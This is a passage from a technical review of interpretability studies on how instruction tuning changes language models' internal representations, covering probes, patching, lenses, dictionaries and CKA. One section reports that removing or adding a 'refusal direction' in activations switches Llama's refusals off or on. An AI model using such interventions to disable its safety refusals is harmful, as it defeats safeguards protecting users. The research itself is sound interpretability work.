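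Percentages of raw accuracy are a poor scale here because guessing already gives 0.5. If we count only accuracy above 0.5, tuning removes 89% of Qwen3-0.6B's margin in behaviour and 24% of its margin in the probe. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures are 86% and 60%. These figures seem to support the claim well, even in the pair that seemed to contradict it, but 0.5 is too low a baseline for the best of many probes, and a higher one would make the probe's proportional loss larger. The 89% is also a share of a small margin, since the base Qwen model gave only 9 more correct replies out of 96 than guessing would give.

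The scores by sentence type suggest a simpler explanation for Qwen3-0.6B, that tuning changed which name the model picks by default. On the direct question, the base model gets 0.708 of the "promised" sentences and 0.375 of the "told" sentences right, while the tuned model gets 0.250 and 0.583. This means the base model picks the first name in about two thirds of all sentences and the tuned model in about one third, and neither makes much use of the verb. The change in default produces the largest gap in the paper, 0.250 for behaviour against 0.903 for the probe.

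When Lu and colleagues showed the options in both orders and averaged the results, the fall in behavioural accuracy after tuning mostly disappeared. Qwen3-0.6B went from 0.531 to 0.500 when choosing between the names, and from 0.552 to 0.562 when choosing between labels. Averaging matters even more for their claim that the gap persists in a large model. With the paraphrase prompt, the tuned Qwen3-14B gets only 0.583 of the "promised" sentences right, while the probe's score is perfect. With both orders averaged, the model gets 0.938 or 0.958. So the 14B model can use nearly all of what the probe finds if the prompt doesn't favour one option.

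### The ten-layer shift

Accuracy can't show at which layer information becomes usable, so Lu and colleagues also patched activations. They took the residual stream at the two names and at "leave" after some layer $L$ from one sentence (the donor) and patched it into a prompt about another sentence of the same type and language. A rescue is a wrong reply that becomes right. Since any disturbance might flip a reply, they compared donors that the model handles correctly with donors that it gets wrong:

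$$\mathrm{lift}(L) = \mathrm{rescue\ rate}_{\text{correct donors}}(L) - \mathrm{rescue\ rate}_{\text{wrong donors}}(L)$$

A positive lift means correct donors transfer something helpful that wrong donors lack. The results for direct questions about "promised" sentences were as follows.

| Model | Best probe layer | Most effective patch layer | Lift there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 18 | 18 to 20 | +0.21 |
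| Llama-3.2-1B base | 7 | 9 | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | +0.19 |

In the base models, the patch works best at or near the layer where the probe reads best, but in the tuned models it works best ten layers later. Lu and colleagues infer that tuning moves the usable form of the answer to later layers, leaving a stretch of layers where a probe can recover the answer but the model can't yet use it. The probe's best layer hardly moves, from 18 to 16 in Qwen3-0.6B, so tuning would delay when the model can use the answer but not when a probe can read it.

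Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so layer 26 is almost at the top, where a patch at the answer position would succeed nearly automatically. But Lu and colleagues patched the names and "leave", which come earlier in the prompt, so the patched information must still reach the answer position through attention heads in the last one or two layers. That makes the effect at layer 26 not trivial, although it's surprising that so much information would still be moving so late. The lateness of the layer is less of a concern in Qwen3-14B, where layer 27 of 40 is only two thirds of the way up.

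How far the layer moves is much less certain. The figure of ten uses the probe's best layer for both sentence types together in the tuned Qwen3-0.6B. On "promised" sentences alone, that model's best probe is at layer 19, which makes the distance seven. For Qwen3-14B, a probe that reads different positions, with an accuracy of 0.986, peaks at layer 22, which makes the distance five. Comparing patching results before and after tuning avoids having to choose between probe results. In Qwen3-0.6B, the most effective layer to patch moves from 18–20 before tuning to 26 after, or six to eight layers later. This is the only before-and-after comparison, because Lu and colleagues did not patch a tuned Llama or the base Qwen3-14B.

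The close match in the base models is partly due to the study's design. Lu and colleagues tested patches only from the best probe layer upwards, so they couldn't have found a more effective layer below it. In both base models, the lift declines steadily after its early peak, as it also would if the true peak were at a lower layer.

There were also very few wrong replies to rescue. Going by the accuracies, the base Qwen3-0.6B got 7 of the 24 "promised" questions wrong, the tuned one 18, and Qwen3-14B only 5. Each wrong reply can be paired with several donors, but these pairs aren't independent. The measure can also be unstable. On the "told" sentences, the lift in the tuned Qwen3-0.6B goes from −0.35 at layers 22 to 24 to +0.35 at layer 26. In Qwen3-14B it is −0.42 at layer 27, where the lift on "promised" sentences is highest. Lu and colleagues read the negative values as a sign that the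 model hasn't yet committed to a name. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation for Qwen3-14B, which got only four "told" questions wrong.

They also tried pushing the activations along the direction that the probe uses to tell the two answers apart. In the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, this flipped none of the 32 replies they tested, at any strength. So the model probably doesn't rely on the probe's direction, at that layer or later. This is consistent with a gap between an answer being readable and being usable, but it also makes the probe's layer a less reliable starting point for measuring a delay.

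The shift is consistent with the larger convergence gap in Zhou's tuned models, and it is the most direct evidence so far that tuning can make a correct answer usable at a later layer. Testing whether it holds up would require a few hundred sentences, a sweep over all layers, and both the base and tuned models from several pairs.

### Moral framing

Tuning can also make a model use information that its base model does not use. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote three versions of each, one sympathetic to the person who acted, one condemning, and one abstract. They gave these texts to the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B and measured each model's judgment as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Switching from the condemning to the sympathetic version raised this score by 12.18 logits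 in the tuned model (interval 9.48 to 14.82). In the base model, the score barely changed (0.04, interval −0.09 to 0.16).

A linear probe could still distinguish the sympathetic texts from the condemning ones in both models. Its accuracy was at least 0.85 at every layer and peaked at 0.92 in the base model and 0.97 in the tuned one. The framing is readable throughout both models, but it affects only the tuned model's judgment.

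To see where the two come together, Konrad and colleagues compared two directions in the residual stream. One is the average difference between sympathetic and condemning texts at layer $\ell$. The other is the difference between the columns of $W_U$ for "Yes" and "No", which is the direction that raises "Yes" over "No" in the output:

$$\rho(\ell) = \cos\left(\bar{S}_\ell - \bar{C}_\ell,\; W_U[\text{Yes}] - W_U[\text{No}]\right)$$

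In the base model, this cosine stays at or below 0.052 across all 34 layers. In the tuned model, it stays under 0.05 up to layer 22 and then rises to 0.31 at layer 25. Replacing the output of ten attention heads in layers 23 to 25 with its average removed 59% of the shift in judgment, while doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads removed none.

Patching puts the date earlier. Konrad and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with that from the other version of the same dilemma, and computed how much of the natural difference the patch recovered:

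$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{unpatched}}{\text{donor} - \text{unpatched}}$$

At layer 20, patching the condemning version into the sympathetic one recovered 0.885 of the difference, and patching in the opposite direction recovered 0.521. So the framing is usable at the last position by layer 20, a few layers before it lines up with "Yes" and "No". A logit lens at layer 20 shows almost no difference between the versions, so in this case it detects the information only after it has become usable.

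Konrad and colleagues say the framing has no causal effect on the base model's judgment, but there is almost no difference in the base model for a patch to recover. They computed $R$ only for dilemmas where the two scores differ by at least 2 logits, and the narrow interval around 0.04 implies that the typical difference in the base model was well under 1. The base model may not connect the framing to a judgment, or it may not treat the prompt as calling for one. Giving it a few solved examples first would help distinguish these possibilities.

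The probe may also be picking up style. A sympathetic account uses different words from a condemning one, and a probe that scores 0.85 even in the earliest layers is probably responding to vocabulary. *Shingeki no Features*, a related study of 40 dilemmas in Gemma 3 4B, controlled for writing style, and its probes still peaked at 80%, well above chance. But steering the model along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference in judgment, so this direction alone doesn't account for what the whole-state patch carries over.

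It isn't clear how general the finding is. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and finds that the moral signal the models use lies in a small set of directions. Those directions can already be recovered from the base models. Training on example replies reshapes them, but later preference training does not. This fits Konrad and colleagues' view that tuning works on structure already present. But *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports no general increase in the size of moral effects. Summed over all attention heads, the raw effect on its moral test pairs fell by 13% to 48% with tuning in the four smaller models. In the three larger ones, the change ranged from a 14% fall to a 20% rise.

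### Motives in a whistleblowing story

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, publicly registered their hypotheses and decision rules before the final run. They gave the model a story about a physician who learns that a colleague bills an insurer for services never provided, and who either keeps quiet or reports it. The model then rated statements about the physician's motive from 1 to 6. Just before the rating, they applied probes for four motives, trained on separate short texts that state why someone acted.

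Wu and Shi accept a layer only if its probe passes several checks. The probe must separate the motives on unseen events with an area under the curve of at least 0.8, and adding an irrelevant sentence must barely change its reading. The probe for intent to harm must also not react to a sentence that denies such an intent. They tested every third layer of Gemma 4 12B, from layer 6 upwards, and these layers passed.

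| Motive | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 15, 18, 27 to 45 | 18, 21 |
| Concern for others | 33 to 45 | none |
| Self-interest | 27 to 45 | none |
| Intent to harm | 27 to 45 | 27, 45 |

That makes 28 valid readouts in the tuned model and 4 in the base model. Where both models have a valid layer, the first valid layer is no later in the tuned model. For duty, it is layer 15 in the tuned model and layer 18 in the base model, and for intent to harm it is layer 27 in both. These results give no sign that tuning delays readability, and they suggest that it makes motives readable at more layers.

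The comparison is only descriptive, though. The tuned model was prompted with its chat template, while the base model got four example ratings and no template. The base model's ratings also barely separated the motives. Its ratings for texts stating a motive and texts stating its opposite differed by about half a point on the six-point scale, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 points for the tuned model. Wu and Shi therefore call their registered comparison of the two models uninformative. A failed check also doesn't mean that a layer lacks the information, since a reading can be accurate on the training texts and still shift too much when an unrelated sentence, such as one about Tuesday afternoon, is added.

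Wu and Shi's main result concerns only the tuned model, but it bears on the ordering that Lu and colleagues found. They put the probe's reading and the model's rating on one scale, where texts that state the motive are at 1 and texts that state its opposite are at 0. For self-interest and intent to harm, the two agreed within the margin of error in the registered conditions. For duty and concern for others, the rating was higher than the probe's reading by 0.49 to 0.74, so the probe's reading doesn't limit what the model can express. The rating probably depends on something that a linear probe for the motive misses, such as a habit of describing people who report fraud in generous terms.

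Wu and Shi had the same problem with steering as Lu and colleagues. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had almost no effect on the rating until the push was so strong that the model stopped answering with a digit. Steering worked well when they instead used the difference between the average activations for a motive and for its opposite. Adding most of that difference at layer 33 raised the ratings for intent to harm and for self-interest to the level of human participants. So a direction that separates two answers almost perfectly can have little effect on the output, even when another direction at the same layer has a strong effect.

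### A readable answer need not be a decision

Even if a probe finds a model's eventual answer at layer 20 and a patch there changes the next word, the model may not have decided on that answer by then. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested whether such evidence shows a decision in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning usually names several candidate answers. Just before a name appears, the activations have to contain whatever the model needs to write it, so a probe at that point may be detecting the next word rather than the conclusion.

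Han and colleagues separated the two with logic puzzles in which the model mentions a wrong candidate before it first names the right one. They trained two probes of the same kind at the token just before the wrong candidate, one to predict that candidate and the other to predict the final answer. All the runs they analysed ended in the correct answer.

| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
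|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The final answer is barely readable, if at all, when the next candidate is almost perfectly readable. In Qwen3.5-4B, this held at every layer from 20 up, while at layer 16 neither was readable. The final answer becomes readable shortly before the model writes it, rising from 0.182 sixteen tokens ahead to 0.857 one token ahead. Without the first experiment, that rise would look like the moment when the model decides on its answer.

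In a follow-up by Han and colleagues, the order reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering multiple-choice exam questions, so the earlier result isn't a general rule. At layer 22, the final answer was readable at 0.628 above the baseline and the next option letter at 0.230 above it. The final answer was already readable at 0.402 above the baseline before the model had mentioned any option. The task, model and type of probe all changed between the two experiments, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some probes didn't train properly.

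The follow-up also included 102 questions that the model got wrong. On these, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. Its training labels were the model's answers, so it learned to predict what the model would say. Lu and colleagues used the correct answers as labels, and their probes found the right name in sentences where the model went on to choose the wrong one. "The answer is readable" can therefore refer to the model's answer or the correct one, depending on the training labels.

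An intervention doesn't settle the matter by itself either, because usability, like readability, depends on which output is measured. In an exploratory test on the puzzles, Han and colleagues took the layer-20 state from just before one candidate's name and inserted it just before another's. In 70% of cases the model then wrote the name of the candidate the state came from, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%.

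Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make a similar case about plans. They point out that a probe could easily predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but nobody would call that planning. They asked several models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained probes on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict the animal. For Llama-3 8B the probes did fairly well, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false ones) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly all layers. They then replaced the activations at that token, at every layer at once, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

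This matters when comparing a base model with its tuned version if only the tuned model starts its reply with the answer, as in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. A probe just before the reply could then find the answer more easily in the tuned model simply because the answer is the next word that model will produce. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by probing the names inside the sentence, before the model has any question to answer.

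## How much does instruction tuning change the internal representations?

Researchers have measured how much instruction tuning changes a model's internal representations, because a change in how the middle layers encode information could make answers seem to form later than they do. In most tests, tools built on a base model still work on the tuned model, and the largest changes are in the last layers. The clearest exception is refusal. But two models can be almost identical by these measures and still settle on their answers at different layers.

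### A lens copied from LLaMA to Vicuna

The early evidence comes from Belrose and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B, with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer. They copied these into a lens for Vicuna 13B but kept Vicuna's own output matrix for the last step. For comparison, they trained a second lens on Vicuna itself. They trained both lenses on RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training text, and measured the KL divergence between each lens's decoded distribution and Vicuna's final one. On RedPajama text, the copied lens was worse than the one trained on Vicuna by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On Anthropic's Helpful Harmless conversations, the two did not differ significantly. They concluded that tuning hardly affects the representations that the lens uses.

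The 0.3 figure is in bits per byte. At four bytes per token, it comes to 1.2 bits, or 0.83 nats, per token, which is about as large as the excess gap of 0.762 nats that Zhou found with the tuned lens. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since 0.3 is a worst case and the two studies put the distributions in opposite orders. Still, a slightly ill-fitting lens could in the worst case produce a gap as large as the one Zhou attributes to later settling. The result on conversations is more reassuring, because Vicuna was tuned for conversation. But neither lens was trained on conversations, and one that was might have done better than both.

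"Hardly affects" also has a narrow meaning here. The test copied the map from each layer's coordinates to the final layer's but used Vicuna's own output matrix, so it can't show whether tuning changed that matrix, as it did in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also doesn't show that the two models compute the same thing. For a given prompt, Vicuna's layer 20 could hold a very different vector from LLaMA's, and the copied lens would still decode it well as long as each direction represented the same thing in both models. Directions that don't affect the next token at that position could change completely without changing the lens's output.

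*Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić, 2024) describes a network that generates new input and output matrices for a language model so that it can use a different vocabulary. The generator trained for the base Mistral-7B also worked on Mistral-7B-Instruct without extra training, and largely preserved the tuned model's capabilities. So the tuned model's inner layers still seem to take in and put out vectors in roughly the base model's coordinates. However, the test measures only the model's performance, so it could miss small changes.

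### Probes for true statements

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned release and with a version that had only the supervised stage of tuning. They gave each model four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement to label. At the last position of the prompt, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements and used it as a probe:

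$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}, \qquad p = \sigma(h^\top t)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. They fitted the probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Base probe on tuned model | Tuned model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
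| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 98.9 | 95.2 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 |

On the tuned model, the base model's probe scores within four points of the tuned model's own probe, and scores higher on three of the six datasets. For the version with only supervised tuning, the two probes differ by at most 2.2 points.

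On statements about cities, the same probe scores 81% on the base model and 96% on the tuned one. The probe reads the same direction in both models, but more of the tuned model's activations fall on the correct side of the threshold. Tuning either moved the activations for true and false statements further apart along this direction or shifted them all to a better position relative to the threshold.

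Du and colleagues also used the direction $t$ to steer the model. They added it to the residual stream to make the model call false statements true, and subtracted it to make the model call true statements false. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 on the tuned model, and the tuned model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. This fits Wu and Shi's finding that a difference between averages steers well even where a trained probe's direction does not.

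The probe may partly detect the next word, as in Han and colleagues' puzzles, because the word that follows the last position of these prompts is always TRUE or FALSE. If so, the transfer would show that the two models share a direction for choosing a label rather than one for whether a statement about cities is true.

### Where the facts sit

Du and colleagues also used patching to find where in the network the models draw on factual knowledge. They took pairs such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", replaced one activation in the run on the false statement with the corresponding one from the true statement, and measured how far the output moved towards TRUE. They repeated this for every layer and position to map the effects. In both models, the patches that mattered were at the city, the country and the last token. The maps of the base and instruction-tuned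 Llama correlate at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, including one with facts taken from the data for the supervised stage.

These correlations probably overstate the agreement. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero. Most positions have little effect, so most of the map is zero in both models, which by itself raises the correlation. The largest difference at any single point was between 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the maps show that the important positions and layers are broadly the same.

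Du and colleagues learned more by patching activations from one model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always had the same effect in the tuned model, but those from the tuned model often didn't have the same effect in the base model. They infer that the old representations of facts still work after tuning, and that tuning adds new ones that the base model can't use. The base probe's success on the tuned model can't show whether tuning added anything, because the probe detects only what the base model already represented.

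A more confident final distribution can make an answer appear to settle in later layers. Some neurons in the last MLP, called entropy neurons, have large output weights but push all tokens' scores about equally. They change how spread out the final distribution is but barely change the ranking. Du and colleagues identified ten entropy neurons in each model and found that the sets for the base and tuned versions overlap substantially, so the difference in confidence must come mostly from somewhere else.

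### Probes for harmful requests

In many cases, a linear probe fitted to a base model still works after instruction tuning, as Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) showed. The most recent test of transfer is a single-author preprint from October 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos names the 2025 study as the closest earlier work and adds a measurement of how far the relevant direction has moved.

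The training data are 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos fed them to each model without a chat template, averaged the activations over the last eight tokens, and trained a linear probe on the base model's activations. The score is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions, where a safety direction is the average activation for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones.

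| Model pair | Base probe on base | Base probe on tuned | Tuned model's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The base probe scores about as well on the tuned models as on the base models. It scores between 0.010 and 0.027 lower than a probe trained on the tuned model. The results were similar for reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the rotation was between 30° and 35°.

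A direction can turn by 30° with so little effect on the probe because the probe doesn't use all the information in the representation. Suppose that it reads only the first of two coordinates, and that in the base model unsafe prompts lie around $(1, 0)$ and safe ones around $(-1, 0)$. In the tuned model, they lie around $(1, 0.6)$ and $(-1, -0.6)$. The direction from safe to unsafe has turned by 31°, but the first coordinates haven't changed, so neither have the probe's scores. A probe's success therefore can't rule out movement in directions that it ignores. In the distilled models, unrelated directions (such as the one for whether a prompt begins with "How") turned by comparable amounts, so the rotation isn't specific to safety.

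AUC depends only on the order of the prompts' scores, so it can also stay unchanged when all the scores shift together. On a second set of prompts, the base probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound harmful, while the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

A more serious problem is that the probes respond partly to wording. On the second set, their AUC on the base models fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and a text-only classifier scored 0.640. Both models in a pair receive the same words, so a probe that responds to wording would transfer easily between them even if they represented harm quite differently.

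### The refusal exception

Du and colleagues extracted a direction for refusal by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then removed this direction from the instruction-tuned Llama while it processed harmful requests, and added it while the model processed harmless ones. The table gives the share of replies that opened with a refusal.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
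|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| The tuned model itself | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Version with supervised tuning only | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Base model | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The tuned model's own refusal direction controls its refusals almost completely, whereas the base model's direction has almost no effect on them. Du and colleagues also found that the base model's direction has a very low cosine similarity with those of the tuned versions. One exception to the failed transfer is the version with only supervised tuning, where adding the base model's direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.01 to 0.85.

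These results seem to conflict with those of Tsatsos, who built a direction in much the same way and found that instruction tuning rotated it by only 17° to 34°. Differences in method could explain this. Tsatsos compared both models at the same layer and positions, while Du and colleagues searched all layers and positions for the direction that best controlled refusal, and directions from different places in the network may have little in common. Tsatsos also tested whether the harmfulness of a request can be read from the model's representations, whereas Du and colleagues tested whether a direction can be used to control refusal. The base Llama refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its direction may capture that a request is harmful without being connected to refusal. Tuning could build that connection while leaving the representation of harm mostly unchanged, much as Konrad and colleagues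 describe for moral framing.

Du and colleagues cite work by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) in which refusal directions from instruction-tuned models also worked in their base models. For facts, the pattern was reversed, as base activations worked in the tuned model but patching tuned activations into the base model often failed.

### Dictionaries of features

Unlike a probe, which tests one property at a time, a sparse autoencoder covers many at once. This network learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. If a dictionary from the base model can rebuild the tuned model's activations, the two models share most of their directions, including ones nobody thought to test.

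Tsatsos summarises two such tests. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in the tuned Mistral-7B with versions rebuilt from a dictionary, and measured how much of the model's next-token prediction performance remained. The base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% and the tuned model's own dictionary 99.01%. With Gemma v1 2B, though, the base model's dictionary rebuilt the tuned model's activations poorly, so dictionaries don't always transfer well from base to tuned models.

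Galichin and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 pairs. The base models' dictionaries reconstructed the tuned models' activations 7% to 8% worse. The base models' features remained relevant after tuning but were active on different inputs, which the researchers call feature drift. This change is easy to miss with a lens or a dictionary because the model uses the same directions differently.

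### What similarity scores can miss

Some studies compare two models' activations directly, without lenses, probes or dictionaries, and give each layer a score. The simplest score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same input. It doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, but it falls if tuning rotates the coordinates. A few coordinates with very large values can dominate any cosine similarity. Tsatsos compared the safety directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with those of the models trained from it. Without rescaling the coordinates, the cosine similarity varied between 0.63 and 0.99 depending on the prompts and layer, which was too unstable to interpret.

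The most common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take two matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row for each input, holding the activations of the two models at some layer. After centring, $K_X = XX^\top$ contains the similarity of every input to every other input in the first model, and $K_Y$ contains the same for the second. CKA compares these two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_X^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

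It is 1 when the same inputs lie close together in both models. Procrustes distance starts from the same matrices. It scales both to the same size, finds the rotation $R$ (which may include a reflection) that best fits one to the other, and measures what is left:

$$\Delta_P = \min_{R}\ \lVert X - YR \rVert$$

This is 0 for a perfect fit and at most $\sqrt{2}$.

Rotating a model's activations changes neither CKA nor the Procrustes distance. If two inputs have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ in the base model and $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ in the tuned one, CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. But a probe trained on the base model to read the first coordinate would get 0 for both inputs in the tuned model. So a high CKA doesn't show that two models share coordinates. A lens or probe from one model that also works on the other is better evidence that they do.

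CKA can also miss a small change that matters a great deal. Suppose that four inputs have these activations:

| Input | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| B | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| C | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| D | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

Only the sign of the second coordinate differs, and only for C and D. If the second coordinate encodes the answer, the accuracy of a probe that reads it drops from 100% to 50%, which is chance level. But CKA is still 0.9999 because the first coordinate has much more variance.

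### Three ranges of layers in Llama 2

In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) applied CKA to instruction tuning on more than 60 language tasks. They tuned Llama 2 7B on all the tasks together and also made a specialist model for each task. They then compared the base model and the jointly tuned model with every specialist, using the activations at the last token of the instruction.

The base model closely resembles the specialists in the early layers and less so in later ones, where it stays similar to those for sentiment analysis and general-knowledge questions but not to those for translation or summarisation. The jointly tuned model follows a different pattern, and Zhao, Ziser and Cohen divide its layers into three ranges. In layers 1 to 9, it is less similar to many specialists than the base model is. They call these the shared layers and say they hold general representations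 that serve all tasks. In layers 10 to 15, the transition layers, it becomes highly similar to all the specialists. In layers 16 to 32, the refinement layers, it stays similar to them, though somewhat less so.

Other measures also change in the middle range. From the transition layers onward, the jointly tuned model's activations cluster more clearly by type of task than the base model's, and they require more dimensions to account for 99% of their variance. However, for seven tasks that Zhao, Ziser and Cohen had left out of the tuning, they could identify only shared and refinement layers, with no middle range.

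These ranges show where a generalist resembles specialists, not where tuning changed the base model most. The first range also may not be more general. The joint model could train for up to 100,000 steps and the specialists for up to 10,000, so the specialists' early layers may have stayed closer to the base model. All of these results come from a single model, which Zhao, Ziser and Cohen tuned with LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, so full tuning might give different boundaries.

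### Stable middle layers, sensitive final layers

Comparing base and tuned models directly gives a different profile. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because each has a version tuned only with supervised fine-tuning, without preference or reinforcement learning.

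In the 32B model, which has 64 layers, CKA between the base and tuned versions stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then falls to about 0.94 at the last layer. The cosine also falls near the top. The mean shift, which is the distance between the two models' average activations, is below 1 in most layers but rises above 12 in the last five. The other model sizes show the same pattern of stable middle layers and sensitive final ones.

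A CKA of 0.94 is still high, so the sharp drop takes the representations from nearly identical to very similar. The rise in mean shift is harder to judge because it depends on the size of the activations. Zhao, Gong and colleagues report that a measure of overall activation size grows sharply in the last fifth of the layers in both base and tuned models. If the activations are many times larger there, a shift of 12 may be no larger in proportion than a shift of 1 in earlier layers. Averaging over all tokens of a text may also hide changes at the one position where the model is about to answer.

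They found a similar profile in the weights. For each layer, they combined the changes in the four attention matrices into one number:

$$\Delta W_\ell = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \lVert W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

In the 13B model, this is about 0.05 in the early layers and rises to more than 0.10 in the last layer. But these figures come from the researchers' own separate round of fine-tuning, not from the released pair, and they leave out the MLPs. The size of a weight change also doesn't show its effect on the output, since a small change in the right direction may affect the output more than a large one.

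The layers that change most may not be the ones where training helps most. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues applied LoRA to only one middle fifth of the 7B model's layers, the model scored 37.5% on school maths problems, compared with 28% when they spread a similar number of trainable weights over all layers. The 1B model scored 13.5% when they trained only the last fifth of its layers, compared with 19% when they trained all of them.

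### Why do later layers change more?

Zhao, Gong and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens toward the earlier layers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026), another single-author preprint, tests this explanation in 240 training runs on 15 models. None of the runs used instruction data. Their objectives included predicting the next token of Wikipedia text and several tasks unrelated to text generation.

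Billa measured the Procrustes distance between the activations before and after training at seven depths and fitted a straight line to distance against depth. Under ordinary training methods, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs, meaning that the change grew towards the output. These included runs that continued the model's original task of predicting the next token. Almost any further training therefore produces larger changes in late layers, so they aren't a sign that a model has learned to follow instructions.

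To remove the effect of a stronger signal near the output, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer's weights moved by the same proportion at each step. If update size fully explained the slope, this rescaling should eliminate it. The slopes for next-token prediction were as follows.

| Model | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
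| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The slope vanishes in Pythia-160m, shrinks in CodeGen and grows in OPT and GPT-2. In OPT and GPT-2, attention runs first and the MLP works on its result, while in Pythia and CodeGen the two run side by side on the same input. This difference seems to matter in these small models, but the pattern doesn't hold at a larger size, where the slope with equal steps is 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B. Billa concludes that the profile has several causes, and that how much each contributes depends on the model's architecture, objective and size.

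Even with equal steps, accumulation is a simpler possible explanation for a rising profile. The residual stream is a running total, so a change in an early layer is still present in all the later ones. If each of 32 layers changed its output by the same small vector, the total would have moved 32 times as far after the last layer as after the first. The profile would then rise even if the late layers had no special role. Pythia-160m shows that accumulation doesn't always produce a slope, but where a slope remains, the control can't separate accumulation from other causes.

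The change is also much more concentrated in some models than in others. The final layer accounts for 98% to 100% of the change in CKA across the seven depths in GPT-2 and OPT, but 47% in Pythia. Part of such a sudden jump may come from how the activations are recorded. Tsatsos points out that, at least for Qwen2 and Llama models, a widely used software library returns the last layer's activations after the final normalisation and all other layers' activations before it.

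### Shared coordinates, different timing

Even if tuning left every coordinate in place, the two models could still settle on an answer at different depths. In a small invented example, two four-layer models receive the prompt "The capital of France is", and "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible next tokens. One direction in the residual stream gives the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", and it means the same at every layer of both models. The example omits the normalisation step. The table shows this score difference after each layer, the probability of "Paris" that it implies, and the convergence gap in nats.

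| Layer | Base: score | Base: Paris | Base: gap | Tuned: score | Tuned: Paris | Tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
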